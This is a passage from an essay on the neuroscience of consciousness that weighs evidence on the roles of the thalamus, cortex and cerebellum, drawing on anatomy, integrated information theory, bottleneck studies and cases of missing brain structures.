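These proportions are a poor measure of influence. A relay cell in the lateral geniculate nucleus responds to much the same patterns of light as the retinal cells that feed it, even though the retina provides so few of its synapses. *3D electron microscopy and volume-based bouton sorting reveal the selectivity of inputs* lists earlier counts that put the retina's share of synapses in the nucleus as a whole between 5% and 20%. The large size of retinal terminals partly explains the retina's influence. Van Horn and colleagues found that each one makes about nine separate contacts, compared with about one for a terminal from the cortex or brainstem.

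### Drivers, modulators and routes between cortical areas

Some inputs drive a cell, while others only adjust its response, and this distinction accounts for the mismatch. Sherman, in *Functioning of Circuits Connecting Thalamus and Cortex*, calls the two kinds drivers and modulators. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, the retina is the driver. Van Horn and colleagues argue that a driver typically needs few synapses, whereas modulators need many.

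The cortex sends the thalamus both kinds of input. *The Role of Cortico-Thalamo-Cortical Circuits in Language* describes how they differ:

- **Layer 5 axons** end in large terminals on or near the cell body of a relay cell. They act only through fast receptors, so their effect is strong and immediate. The terminals resemble those that bring signals from the senses.
- **Layer 6 axons** end in smaller terminals, many of them further out on the dendrites. They also act through slower receptors, and they send branches to the reticular nucleus on the way.

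Most cortical input to a first-order nucleus comes from layer 6, so this input can adjust signals from the senses but does not replace them. Layer 5 supplies the signals that higher-order nuclei pass from one cortical area to another along transthalamic routes. These routes also occur beyond the early stages of perception. In *Distribution and Morphology of Cortical Terminals in the Cat Thalamus*, Huppé-Gourgues, Abbas Farishta and colleagues (2019) traced axons from one of the highest visual areas in the cat and found both large and small terminals in the thalamus, including the pulvinar complex.

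Two cortical areas connected through the thalamus often have a direct connection as well, so the transthalamic route might add little. Theyel, Llano and Sherman (2010), in *The corticothalamocortical circuit drives higher-order cortex in the mouse*, cut the direct connection between two touch areas in mouse brain slices and found that a strong signal still reached the second area through the thalamus, although experiments in slices cannot show how much an intact brain uses this route.

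The thalamus also passes signals from the cortex to other structures. *Prefrontal-midline thalamic circuitry in rodents* (Viena, 2026) describes two parallel circuits through the thalamus. The prefrontal cortex can influence the hippocampus, which is important for memory, through one nucleus near the midline of the thalamus. A second nucleus connects the prefrontal cortex with the amygdala and other regions involved in stress and motivation. Because the prefrontal cortex projects to both nuclei, it can send signals to different networks at once.

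### Whether the thalamus does more than pass signals on

A pure relay would send out what it received, and some of the thalamus fits that description some of the time. In Overwiening and colleagues' computer model, relay cells in the waking state respond roughly in proportion to the strength of a sensory signal. In a sleep-like state they fire in bursts, and their response is no longer proportional. Even in the waking state, input from the cortex reduces how strongly they respond, so the relay's gain is adjustable.

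The mathematician David Mumford suggested a much larger role. In *On the computational architecture of the neocortex* (1991), he proposed that each cortical area works with a matching part of the thalamus, which serves as an "active blackboard". Suppose some cortical neurons represent a dark line as the edge of an object and others represent it as a shadow. Both groups send signals to the thalamus, whose neurons combine these interpretations into the best current reconstruction and return it to the cortex's input layer for further processing. Mumford's blackboard resembles Merker's best estimate, but he proposed one for each cortical area instead of one for the whole brain, and he offered it as a theory of computation.

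The distinction between drivers and modulators is a problem for Mumford's proposal. If layer 6 can only modulate activity in a first-order nucleus, the cortex can strengthen or weaken the sensory signals on the blackboard but can hardly add new ones. Higher-order nuclei fit the proposal better because layer 5 can drive them. It is also unclear how the thalamus would reconcile two conclusions when its relay cells barely excite one another. The thalamus would have to combine them inside single cells that receive both signals, or through inhibition.

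Michael Halassa's laboratory found evidence for a different role, in which the thalamus changes how well cortical neurons communicate. In *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control* (2017), Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues trained mice to follow one of two rules. A sound cued the mouse to attend to either an upcoming light or an upcoming tone, and the mouse had to remember the rule during a short delay. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired in sequences that differed between the rules. Neurons in the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus stayed active through the delay but fired in much the same way under both rules.

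The thalamus was therefore not sending the rule to the cortex. Yet when the team suppressed the mediodorsal nucleus, the prefrontal neurons no longer held the rule and the mice made more mistakes. Increasing activity in the nucleus strengthened the connections between prefrontal neurons and improved performance. Directly increasing the excitability of the prefrontal cortex instead made its activity less specific to the rule and the mice less accurate.

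This last result bears on whether a simple substitute could replace the thalamus. General stimulation of the cortex did not do what the mediodorsal nucleus does. But the nucleus carried no information about the rule, so a device might replace it by sending the right kind of signal at the right time, without encoding the rule. The experiment concerned attention and memory in mice, and a mouse that forgets a rule may still be fully conscious.

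### Electrical connections in the reticular nucleus

Work published in 2026 describes another way for thalamic channels to affect one another. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly between two neurons, in either direction, through a tiny pore that joins them. Researchers already knew that cells in the reticular nucleus had these connections in young animals. In adults, the fatty insulation around nearby nerve fibres hides the cells, which makes it nearly impossible to record from two at once. The Transmitter's *Mapping the electrical synapses in the thalamus* (2026) explains that some researchers suspected the connections faded as the animal matured.

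Vaughn, Uygun and colleagues (2026), in *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex*, found a way to test this with one electrode. They made reticular cells in mice sensitive to light, then recorded from one cell in a brain slice while shining light on its neighbours one at a time. Activating a neighbour made the recorded cell fire sooner if the two were electrically connected. The team tested 501 pairs in adult tissue and found 83 connections. To check the method, they reduced the protein that forms the channels in another group of mice. Only one of 36 pairs then showed a connection, compared with 12 of 34 when they targeted a related protein that neurons do not make.

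Electrically connected cells had one to four such connections each, reaching up to 100 micrometres. Those numbers are probably too low, because slicing the brain cuts some connections. More importantly, the connections joined different types of reticular cell, which serve different channels between thalamus and cortex. Adult reticular cells appear to have no chemical synapses with one another, although this is disputed and some models assume they do. If they have none, Vaughn and colleagues think the electrical synapses may be the only link between these channels within the thalamus. That may hold for mice, but in primates the thalamus has many local inhibitory cells that could also link them.

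In a computer model, a few short electrical connections were enough to change how a cortical cell responded to its inputs. Mendoza and Haas (2026), in *Electrical Coupling within Thalamocortical Networks Cumulatively Reduces Cortical Correlation to Sensory Inputs*, simulated nine relay cells, nine reticular cells in a ring and one cortical cell. When they lowered the voltage of one reticular cell, its neighbour's voltage changed by a fifth as much, the next cell's by a twentieth and the rest hardly at all. But when inputs arrived at one cell after another, the effects built up along the ring. With stronger electrical connections, the cortical cell fired more and for longer, and its firing followed the sequence of inputs less closely.

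In the model, the signal that reaches the cortex depends partly on how thalamic cells interact, so the thalamus is not a pure relay. But this interaction may not be useful, because a less faithful signal could mean that the thalamus has only blurred its inputs rather than combined them. Vaughn and colleagues also found electrical synapses between inhibitory cells in the cortex, so these synapses are not unique to the thalamus.

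### The claim that survives

The first claim is defensible as a claim about integration. The main cells of the cortex excite one another directly, over short and long distances, far more than those of the thalamus, cerebellum or basal ganglia do. A change in one part of the cortex can therefore affect many others through connections within the cortex. A case for the cortex based on its wiring should rest on this integration rather than on parallelism, which the retina shares.

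If the premise is about integration rather than parallelism, it is harder to conclude that the thalamus is dispensable, because the thalamus contributes to integration by connecting cortical areas through its higher-order nuclei. A defender of the cortex could reply that direct connections between cortical areas do most of the integration and the thalamic routes are backups. The slice experiment doesn't rule this out. The mediodorsal experiment is harder to explain this way, because the connections within the mice's prefrontal cortex were intact but still needed the thalamus to work properly.

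## Whether parallel processing has anything to do with consciousness

The second claim in the argument for the cortex is that consciousness depends on parallelism. This would need support even if the cortex were the only parallel structure in the brain. If the claim is true, a highly parallel structure should contribute a good deal to experience, and a person who lacks one should experience much less. The cerebellum is the obvious test, because it has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons and repeats much the same circuit side by side across its surface.

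### People born without a cerebellum

Cerebellar agenesis is a rare condition in which a person is born with no cerebellum or only a remnant of one. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*, described a living patient and reviewed eight earlier ones, who had problems with movement, speech and mental development that varied in severity. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) shows how widely the severity can vary. A 61-year-old man had poor coordination, slurred speech and severe cognitive impairment. A 26-year-old woman also had slurred speech and misjudged her movements, but had only mild cognitive impairment. In both, the structures above the cerebellum looked normal.

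The mildest case, a man known as H.C., is also the most disputed. He died in London in 1939, aged 76, and anatomists later found by chance that he had only a small nodule where the cerebellum should have been. A story spread that he had moved normally all his life. The neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed this in 1994, saying there was no evidence at all about how H.C. had moved. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, then described old hospital notes and a death certificate that gave H.C.'s occupation as manual labourer. A neurologist who examined him in his late sixties found slow, slurred speech but a fair memory for events in his own life, and noted that he got around unassisted. Boyd admits that none of this shows how well H.C. moved when he was working.

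*Small but Mighty*, an article on misunderstandings about the cerebellum, calls it a "neuromyth" that people born without a cerebellum function normally. Every well-studied case showed evidence of both motor and cognitive impairment, such as late walking, late speech and poor results at school. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* points out that many patients die young and that the data on the behaviour of the rest are few and inconsistent, so the adults in the literature may be the less severely affected ones.

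The cerebellum is therefore important for movement, speech and thought, but these people are evidently conscious. They talk, remember their lives and look after themselves to varying degrees. When a brain develops without a cerebellum, other parts probably take over some of its work. Adults who lose most of the cerebellum to a stroke or an injury have not had the chance to adapt in this way during development. According to Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, these adults walk unsteadily and slur their speech but do not complain that their consciousness has gone or diminished.

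Someone without a cerebellum is missing most of the usual number of neurons, but there is no sign that most of their experience is missing too. This is strong evidence that experience does not depend on the amount of parallel processing in a brain. It is slightly weaker evidence that parallel processing is insufficient for experience, since a healthy cerebellum might have experiences of its own that its owner cannot report. Nobody can rule this out, but the argument for the cortex was supposed to explain the experiences people do report, and hidden experiences in the cerebellum would not help explain those.

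### Why separate modules integrate so little

Integrated information theory has a detailed explanation of why the cerebellum contributes so little to consciousness. It is based on phi, which measures what a set of neurons would lose if cut at its weakest point. A toy example shows why adding parallel units need not raise phi.

Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off. At every step, A copies B's last state and B copies A's. Anyone who knows the present state can predict the next one with certainty, so its probability is p = 1. Now cut the connection from B to A and feed A random noise. A is as likely to be on as off, so the probability of the same next state falls to q = ½. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) measures the loss with a formula of this form:

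loss = p × log₂(p/q) = 1 × log₂(2) = 1 bit

Next, suppose we add a second pair, C and D, which copy each other but have no connection with A and B. We can test whether the four units form a whole by cutting between the two pairs. This cut changes nothing, so p and q are both 1, and log₂(1) = 0. The theory uses the cut that makes the least difference, so phi for the four units is zero, even though each pair scores 1 by itself. (The full calculation applies a similar test to the past and takes the smaller result.) A thousand such pairs would be a thousand tiny systems rather than one large one.

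Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast integrated information with the measure that Claude Shannon devised and communication engineers use. Shannon information, unlike integrated information, adds up across separate channels, so a thousand one-bit channels carry a thousand bits in total. A brain region can therefore be excellent at parallel processing in the engineer's sense while having no integrated information as a whole.

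Tononi and Koch apply this reasoning to the cerebellum, whose modules take in signals and send out results largely independently of one another. The modules have some links, so a cut between them would make a small difference. But when sets of units overlap, the theory counts only the one with the highest phi as conscious, and here the small sets have higher phi than the larger sets that contain them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a six-unit example in which a network of three weakly linked modules splits into three small systems for the same reason, and offers the cerebellum as the real counterpart.

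Nobody has measured phi in a cerebellum, so this argument rests on anatomy, and other theories can explain the same cases. A workspace theorist would say that the cerebellum has no long-range network of its own to broadcast information. Lamme could point out that its granule cells do not excite one another, which allows little feedback. The cerebellum counts against parallelism but does not favour any one of these theories.

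The cortex itself provides a second test, in some ways a cleaner one because the tissue stays the same. In deep sleep, the cortex has just as many neurons, and they keep firing. Tononi and Koch describe experiments in which researchers delivered a pulse to the cortex with a magnetic coil outside the skull and recorded the electrical response. In people who were awake, the pulse set off a complex pattern that spread widely and changed over time. In deep sleep and under several anaesthetics, the response either stayed local or spread in a simple, stereotyped form. An index of the response's complexity had dropped in every individual tested by the time they wrote. The neurons still work in parallel, but they affect one another differently. The cause can't be determined from the recordings, but it could well be the thalamus, as Whyte and colleagues propose.

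### Evidence that the cerebellum affects experience

Most researchers leave the cerebellum out of the discussion, and Coppola (2023), in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, thinks they are too quick to do so. Brain-scanning studies that include the cerebellum repeatedly find that its activity differs between conscious and unconscious people. In one comparison, its connections with two regions of cortex were strongest in healthy people, weaker in patients who showed some signs of awareness, and weakest in those who showed none.

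This correlation has several possible explanations. The cerebellum might help to produce experience, or it might be quiet in unconscious patients because the cortex has stopped sending it signals. It might also take part in activities that usually accompany consciousness, such as planning and speaking. Coppola accepts that the scans cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Stimulation seems more promising because the experimenter intervenes instead of just watching. Magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum can alter how well people judge movement, recognise emotions and remember what they have just seen, and Coppola cites an analysis of 44 studies that found a medium-sized effect on the accuracy of perception. Gentle electrical stimulation has also made some minimally conscious patients more responsive. However, the cerebellum is extensively connected to the cortex, and Coppola (2025),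 *Major theories of consciousness may have been focusing on the wrong part*, warns that stimulating one region may affect another. A change in perception could therefore arise in the cortex, after a signal from the cerebellum alters activity there.

Even if the effect were entirely local, it would show only that the cerebellum can influence the contents of experience, as the eyes can. The cerebellum is necessary for experience only if experience stops without it, and people with cerebellar agenesis are evidence that it does not. Coppola draws the same conclusion, but adds that damage to a mature cerebellum can cause hallucinations and dramatic changes of emotion. The most plausible reading is that the cerebellum adjusts many kinds of experience but is not generally necessary for any of them.

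### Many unconscious processes and one conscious stream

Some theorists go further and associate parallel processing with unconscious work. In the workspace theory of Baars and Dehaene, the parallel networks are unconscious, and conscious access comes one item at a time. As someone reads this sentence, their brain recognises letters, retrieves meanings and keeps the body upright, all at once. Only a fraction of this work is conscious and, as Ward also stresses, people experience its results.

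In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the brain's hardware is parallel and that the stream of conscious thought, in which one idea follows another, is a serial virtual machine running on it. A virtual machine is a program that makes a computer behave as if it had been built differently, as when a modern laptop imitates a 1980s games console. Dennett thought that people acquire much of the serial machine from language and culture, through habits such as talking to themselves. He also denied that everything comes together for an inner observer in any single place in the brain, even though the stream is serial.

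If Dennett is right, inspecting the brain's wiring is a poor way to find out about consciousness, just as inspecting a laptop's chips would not reveal which game console it was imitating. But Dennett's virtual machine explains thinking better than feeling. Anyone who believes that a newborn baby can feel pain will doubt that experience requires habits learned from culture. Dennett would have replied that the raw feel of pain does not exist as most people imagine it.

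### Timing the bottleneck

Psychologists can measure how much of the mind's work is serial by giving people two quick tasks in succession, such as pressing a key to show whether a tone was high or low and then naming a letter. The closer together the tone and the letter come, the longer people take to name the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

The standard explanation divides each task into perceiving, choosing a response and carrying it out. Suppose, for illustration, that these stages take 100, 150 and 100 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 350. Suppose also that the brain can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time, which creates a bottleneck. The brain is then choosing its response to the tone from 100 to 250 milliseconds after the tone begins. If the letter appears at 50 milliseconds, the brain has recognised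 it by 150 but must wait until 250 to choose a response, a delay of 100 milliseconds.

| Letter appears after the tone by | Wait at the bottleneck | Time to name the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 150 ms | 500 ms |
| 50 ms | 100 ms | 450 ms |
| 100 ms | 50 ms | 400 ms |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 350 ms |
| 300 ms | 0 ms | 350 ms |

The model also predicts what should happen when the letter is faint, so that perceiving it takes 150 milliseconds instead of 100. If the letter appears long after the tone, people should name it 50 milliseconds later than they would a clear one. If it appears only 50 milliseconds after the tone, the faintness should not delay naming, because the extra perceptual work happens while later processing of the letter would have been on hold anyway. Harold Pashler and James Johnston reported a pattern of this kind in 1989, which is good evidence that perception runs in parallel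 with other work and that a later stage does not.

It is less clear that the serial part is consciousness. In the example, the person may see the letter well before they can choose a response to it. Lamme, who separates experience from access, could say that the experiment measures the timing of a decision, and that seeing the letter is as parallel as the rest of vision.

### Ten bits per second

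Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, a small fraction of the information that enters the brain. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. Each keystroke carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which they cannot predict.

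Typing might be limited by the fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. A card memoriser who learned the order of a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Estimates are higher for speech (39 bits per second) and for recognising objects (30 to 50), so the figure of 10 bits per second is best read as an order of magnitude.

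The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister calculate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, which gives 1.6 billion bits per second, or roughly 100 million times what the typist uses. They attribute much of the gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina sends out a million signals at once, and the primary visual cortex analyses them in some 10,000 modules. Yet people can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one.

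The ratio is uncertain because its two figures are calculated differently. The typist's figure allows for the predictability of English, but the eye's figure is a maximum capacity that doesn't allow for the predictability of scenes, in which neighbouring cones usually receive similar light. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, so measuring there would alone cut the ratio to 10 million. No plausible correction would close the gap.

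Another objection concerns what the estimate counts. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not slight differences in how hard they press it. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher" rate. For conscious tasks, though, he found their argument "pretty airtight". If he is right on both points, his objection strengthens the association between parallel processing and unconscious work.

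The more serious difficulty is that behaviour may be a poor guide to how much someone experiences. A typist sees the desk, hears the traffic and feels the chair, but types nothing about them. Zheng and Meister respond that people overestimate how much they see, because they can get detail from any part of a scene just by looking there. Vision loses much of its sharpness and colour a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and people asked to shut their eyes and describe a dinner party remember surprisingly little of it. These are good reasons to doubt that experience contains a billion bits per second, but they do not show that it contains only ten, since people could experience things that they forget or never use.

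Nobody knows why the serial limit exists. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that explanations based on limited neural resources are "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. One suggestion is that the limit exists because brains evolved to steer bodies, and a body can go only one way at a time. If so, the limit may reveal little about experience.

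Zheng and Meister also raise a problem for explaining consciousness by how parallel the cortex is. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, and their circuits are broadly similar, yet the prefrontal cortex seems to support slow, serial thought and the visual cortex fast, parallel vision. Both areas have parallel hardware, so its presence can't explain the difference.

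### The best defence of parallelism

Experience seems to contain many things at once rather than one after another. Someone who looks out over a harbour sees the boats, the water and the sky together, each in its place. In Tononi and Koch's example, a reader sees "HONEYMOON" on a blank page as a whole word, which is a different experience from seeing "HONEY" and "MOON" separately. A defender of parallelism can argue that an experience with many parts needs many neurons to represent them simultaneously. This point holds even though people overestimate how much detail they see, because a blurred harbour still has a left side and a right side.

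One reply is that a scene can seem simultaneous without the brain processing it all at once. Old television sets lit one point of the picture at a time, yet viewers saw a complete image. The comparison is imperfect, because the viewer's eyes and brain combined the points. If the brain processed a scene point by point, it would still need to store the earlier points while it processed the later ones, and to relate them to one another.

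The defence is stronger if it appeals to integration. A set of units can act as a whole only if its members can affect one another, and integrated information theory requires them all to be present at once, though they need not all be active. Tononi and Koch predict that a nearly silent cortex could still support experience if its neurons were able to fire, because a neuron that stays quiet when it could have fired also constrains what happens next. Making those neurons unable to fire would end the experience, although their activity would look the same. The theory requires many interacting parts, regardless of how many computations they carry out.

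Workspace theory also allows for parallel processing within each conscious moment. Conscious contents occur "one at a time", as Dehaene puts it, but each involves ignition, in which neurons across much of the brain are active together.

### Better candidates than parallelism

Parallel processing is not sufficient for experience, at least of the kind people can report. The cerebellum has a great deal of it but contributes little to experience, and the cortex keeps much of it in dreamless sleep. A human brain could hardly manage without parallel processing, because neurons are slow. A cortical neuron typically fires a few times a second, so a brain that used its neurons one at a time would take far too long to recognise a face. Parallelism could therefore be a practical requirement for speed rather than a requirement for experience itself.

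Theories disagree about whether a much faster serial system could be conscious. On workspace theories, it should be enough that information becomes available throughout the system in the right way, however the hardware achieves this. Tononi and Koch hold that a conscious system must have parts that actually affect one another at the same time. Parallelism does not explain experience on either view, since the cerebellum's modules also work at the same time.

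Broadcasting, feedback and integration are better candidates than parallelism because each could account for differences that parallelism cannot, such as the one between a sleeping cortex and a waking one. All three concern how the parts of a system influence one another, so they give less support for leaving out the thalamus. The strongest support comes from integrated information theory. Tononi and Koch report simulations in which a loop could leave the conscious set of neurons and return to it without becoming part of it, and they use these to exclude circuits that run from the cortex to deeper structures and back. But the simulations show only that such a loop can remain outside the set. Whether the loops through the thalamus do so depends on how strongly thalamic and cortical cells constrain one another, which nobody has measured well enough to settle the question.

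## What brain damage and missing brain parts show

Studying people and animals that have lost the thalamus or the cortex tests whether experience needs these structures more directly than anatomy, which cannot settle the question alone. But if experience is lost along with a structure, that loss does not by itself show whether the structure is part of what makes up experience or only enables it.

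It is hard to tell whether experience has stopped. Doctors rely mainly on behaviour, and they may misdiagnose as many as 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness when they do not use a sensitive standardised scale, according to *Different diseases, same circuits* (Toker and Monti, 2025). About a quarter of unresponsive patients have mental abilities that they cannot express by moving but that brain scans or recordings of brain waves can detect. The opposite mistake, attributing experience to someone who only reacts, is harder to catch because no accepted test would reveal it.

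### Children born without most of their cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cortex, often after a stroke, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. The brainstem usually survives. Doctors have often classed these children as vegetative and expected them to die within weeks, but some live for decades. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, traced 357 people with the diagnosis, the oldest aged 35.

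The neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues described four such children in 1999, all living with families who had bonded with them. As Coppola summarises the report, the children told toys apart and played with them, preferred certain kinds of music, and became anxious around strangers. Each had a little cortex left. Their neurologists had predicted with complete certainty that all four would remain vegetative. Shewmon's group thought such predictions could be self-fulfilling, because people give little company or stimulation to a child they believe is unaware, and children need both to develop.

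Merker (2007) came to the same view after spending a week with five families in October 2004. The children were between ten months and five years old and were missing roughly 80% of their brains, according to Bower's *Consciousness in the Raw*. They turned towards sounds, smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when something upset them. When an adult they knew played with them, they could go from smiles to giggles to great excitement. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a favourite toy, presumably because they had learned what would happen.

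Five children are a small sample. Aleman and Merker later surveyed 108 caregivers reached through a support group. About 90 answered each question.

| What caregivers were asked about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Can hear | 93% |
| Knows the immediate family | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Can see | 31% (another 39% said "sometimes") |
| Works switches on purpose | 31% |
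| Takes turns in play | 16% |
| Has ever turned to or touched a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

Parents may read more into their child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that wishful parents would hardly have given so many disappointing answers, with three-quarters saying that their child did not give hugs or kisses. Such answers are good evidence that the caregivers reported behaviour honestly, but not that they interpreted it correctly. They inferred pain mostly from crying, and it is disputed whether crying expresses a feeling in these children. The survey also relied on volunteers, and nobody checked how much cortex each child had.

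### Whether leftover cortex explains the behaviour

Hydranencephaly rarely destroys the whole cortex. Parts of the occipital lobe often survive, as do strips along the midline and the underside of the temporal lobe. Merker doubts that these remnants do much, because they are often scarred or cut off from the thalamus.

Merker's better argument compares hearing with vision. Some visual cortex commonly survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does, so if the remaining cortex produced the children's abilities, they should see better than they hear. The survey found that they hear better than they see. Their hearing makes sense if it depends on the brainstem, whose auditory pathways are intact, while the condition often damages the optic nerve. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* (2007) reports that none of the five children tested responded to anything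 more than five degrees from the centre of their view, although two could fix their gaze steadily.

This comparison makes it unlikely that the child hears with leftover cortex, but leftover cortex could still help make the child conscious of sounds the brainstem processes. Children with no cortex at all are better evidence on that question. Coppola found one modern example, a three-year-old girl whose scans showed none. Clinicians who knew her told Coppola that she recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played with some purpose, and one said that she "definitely felt emotions". These are private recollections, though, not the results of a formal examination.

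An older case has better anatomical evidence. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper published a detailed account, with film, of a girl who smiled normally. Merker reports that the autopsy found no neural tissue above her thalamus, and that even the thalamus had not been functional. If she felt anything, experience can occur without a cortex or a working thalamus. But Coppola also describes a patient whom doctors had judged vegetative and whose autopsy found no neocortex. That patient learned simple associations, and turned away and vocalised in apparent discomfort. Either the doctors failed to recognise that the patient was conscious, or an unconscious person can do all these things.

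Aleman and Merker offer a further sign of consciousness. Sixty per cent of caregivers said that their child sometimes drifted off with a blank stare, and most of these found it easy to tell when the child was "back". If consciousness lapses and returns, the child must have been conscious to begin with. However, a lapse in responsiveness alone would look the same, and nobody has studied the episodes physiologically in these children. If they are true absence seizures, they may even count against the argument, because such seizures normally depend on the cortex and thalamus interacting, so some of the leftover cortex may still work.

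A philosopher's blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, proposes looking at sleep instead, because distinct REM and non-REM phases would be evidence that the children have experiences. The mother of an eight-year-old girl with hydranencephaly replied that her daughter's eyes often moved rapidly in sleep. But the brainstem generates REM sleep, so its outward signs should appear whether or not the child dreams.

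### Animals and adults who lose cortex later

A brain that never had a working cortex may develop differently from one that loses it. Deeper structures could take over some of the cortex's work, so these children may show what a reorganised brain can do rather than what the brainstem normally does. Researchers can test this in animals by removing the cortex at different ages.

Coppola reviews decades of such experiments. Rats without a cortex still mate, groom themselves, look after their young and learn simple associations. They play almost exactly as other rats do, but are worse at hoarding and skilled movements. Cats without a cortex are indistinguishable from other cats for their first month, after which their social behaviour increasingly differs. Animals that lose the cortex as adults do worse at some things, including maternal care, than those that lose it at birth. They still show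 fear and anger, learn a little and seek human company, though observers mostly report that signs of joy disappear. Reorganisation of the brain early in life therefore cannot explain all the behaviour that survives.

Primates may depend more on their cortex. In 1914, Johann Karplus and Alois Kreidl reported on seven macaques that lived for more than a day after operations to remove the cortex from one hemisphere and then the other. Only one recovered substantially. A monkey that survived for 26 days walked, hopped, scratched itself and startled at another monkey's call. Some of the monkeys still had small remnants of cortex. Travis and Woolsey later removed the whole neocortex of two adult macaques, one of which could right itself and walk unaided. The animals in both studies may not have had time to recover fully, so a monkey without a cortex can probably do more than these results show.

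None of these experiments shows that the animals felt anything. Cats that have lost everything in front of the hypothalamus can still produce a complete display of anger, but cats that have lost the hypothalamus too cannot, so the display evidently depends on it. As with the smiling children, it is unclear whether any feeling accompanies the display.

Adults who lose part of the cortex usually lose some kinds of experience and keep the rest. Coppola cites 11 patients with damage to one precuneus, a region on the inner surface of each parietal lobe. Their symptoms included failing to recognise themselves and feeling that a limb was fading or acting by itself. People with damage to both parietal lobes may be aware of only one part of a scene at a time. One child who developed almost no frontal lobes had poor attention and abstract thinking at age eight, but fairly normal emotions, language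 and memory. Another patient, with damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex, seemed so disconnected in a filmed examination that some researchers inferred a loss of experience. Coppola objects that the patient followed more than one command, which by ordinary clinical standards rules out complete unawareness.

The evidence includes no adult who has lost the whole cortex and nothing else. Textbooks list widespread destruction of the cortex as a cause of coma, and *Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan* (Kinney, Korein and colleagues, 1994) mentions vegetative patients with almost total destruction of the cortex. Coppola replies that the usual causes of such destruction are metabolic or toxic, so they probably harm deeper structures too. Toker and Monti list acute intermittent porphyria, which can produce lesions in the cortex of both hemispheres, among rare causes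 of coma, but it is a metabolic disease, so the same doubt applies. An adult human brain may therefore need its cortex for any experience, even if an infant's does not.

### Karen Ann Quinlan's brain

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when her heart and breathing stopped in 1975, after she took sedatives and alcohol. She lived for ten more years in a vegetative state. Kinney and colleagues expected to find the worst damage in her cortex but found it in her thalamus. Later writers, including Ward, have often cited her as someone who lost consciousness with a largely intact cortex.

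The autopsy report supports only a weaker claim. Her brain weighed 835 grams, against a normal 1,300. Severe scarring ran along the top of both hemispheres, from the back of the frontal lobes to the edge of the occipital lobes. The tips of the occipital lobes, including the primary visual cortex, had also lost a great many neurons, and several other areas had smaller scars. The cerebellum was badly damaged. Elsewhere the cortex had no obvious loss of neurons, so Kinney and colleagues call it "otherwise relatively well-preserved". Someone who locates experience in the posterior cortex could still attribute her loss of consciousness to the parietal and occipital scars, although part of the lower parietal lobe was spared.

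In the thalamus, the mediodorsal nucleus, the pulvinar and most of the intralaminar nuclei were severely damaged, while a few nuclei near the midline had almost no damage. The parts of the brainstem that arouse the brain were intact. Kinney and colleagues concluded that thalamic damage was the chief cause of her condition but probably not the only one. In *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan* (1994), a letter to the same journal, Havton, Ohara and colleagues objected that the analysis rested entirely on qualitative judgements of how far each region had wasted away.

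Some of the thalamic damage may have resulted from the death of the cortex, since thalamic neurons often degenerate after they lose the cortex they project to. But this does little to explain the severe loss in the mediodorsal nucleus, which connects mainly with the prefrontal cortex, where neurons had survived. The case is good evidence that the thalamus matters to awareness, but it cannot show that losing the thalamus alone would abolish awareness.

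### Staying awake without a thalamus

Quinlan's cycles of sleep and waking suggest that wakefulness depends little on the thalamus. Kinney and colleagues point out that several of the brain's arousal systems reach the cortex by routes that bypass it. Those routes could explain why the cats that lost most of the thalamus still behaved as if awake. However, *Regulation of cortical activity and arousal by the matrix cells* says that the lesions in early experiments in general were either incomplete or so broad that they also cut nerve fibres passing through the area.

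In 2011 Patrick Fuller and colleagues damaged parts of rats' brains with a method that kills cell bodies but spares the fibres passing through. Rats with extensive thalamic damage stayed awake as usual. Rats fell into a coma after damage to the basal forebrain, a group of structures near the base of the brain, or to a small region in the upper brainstem that sends signals there.

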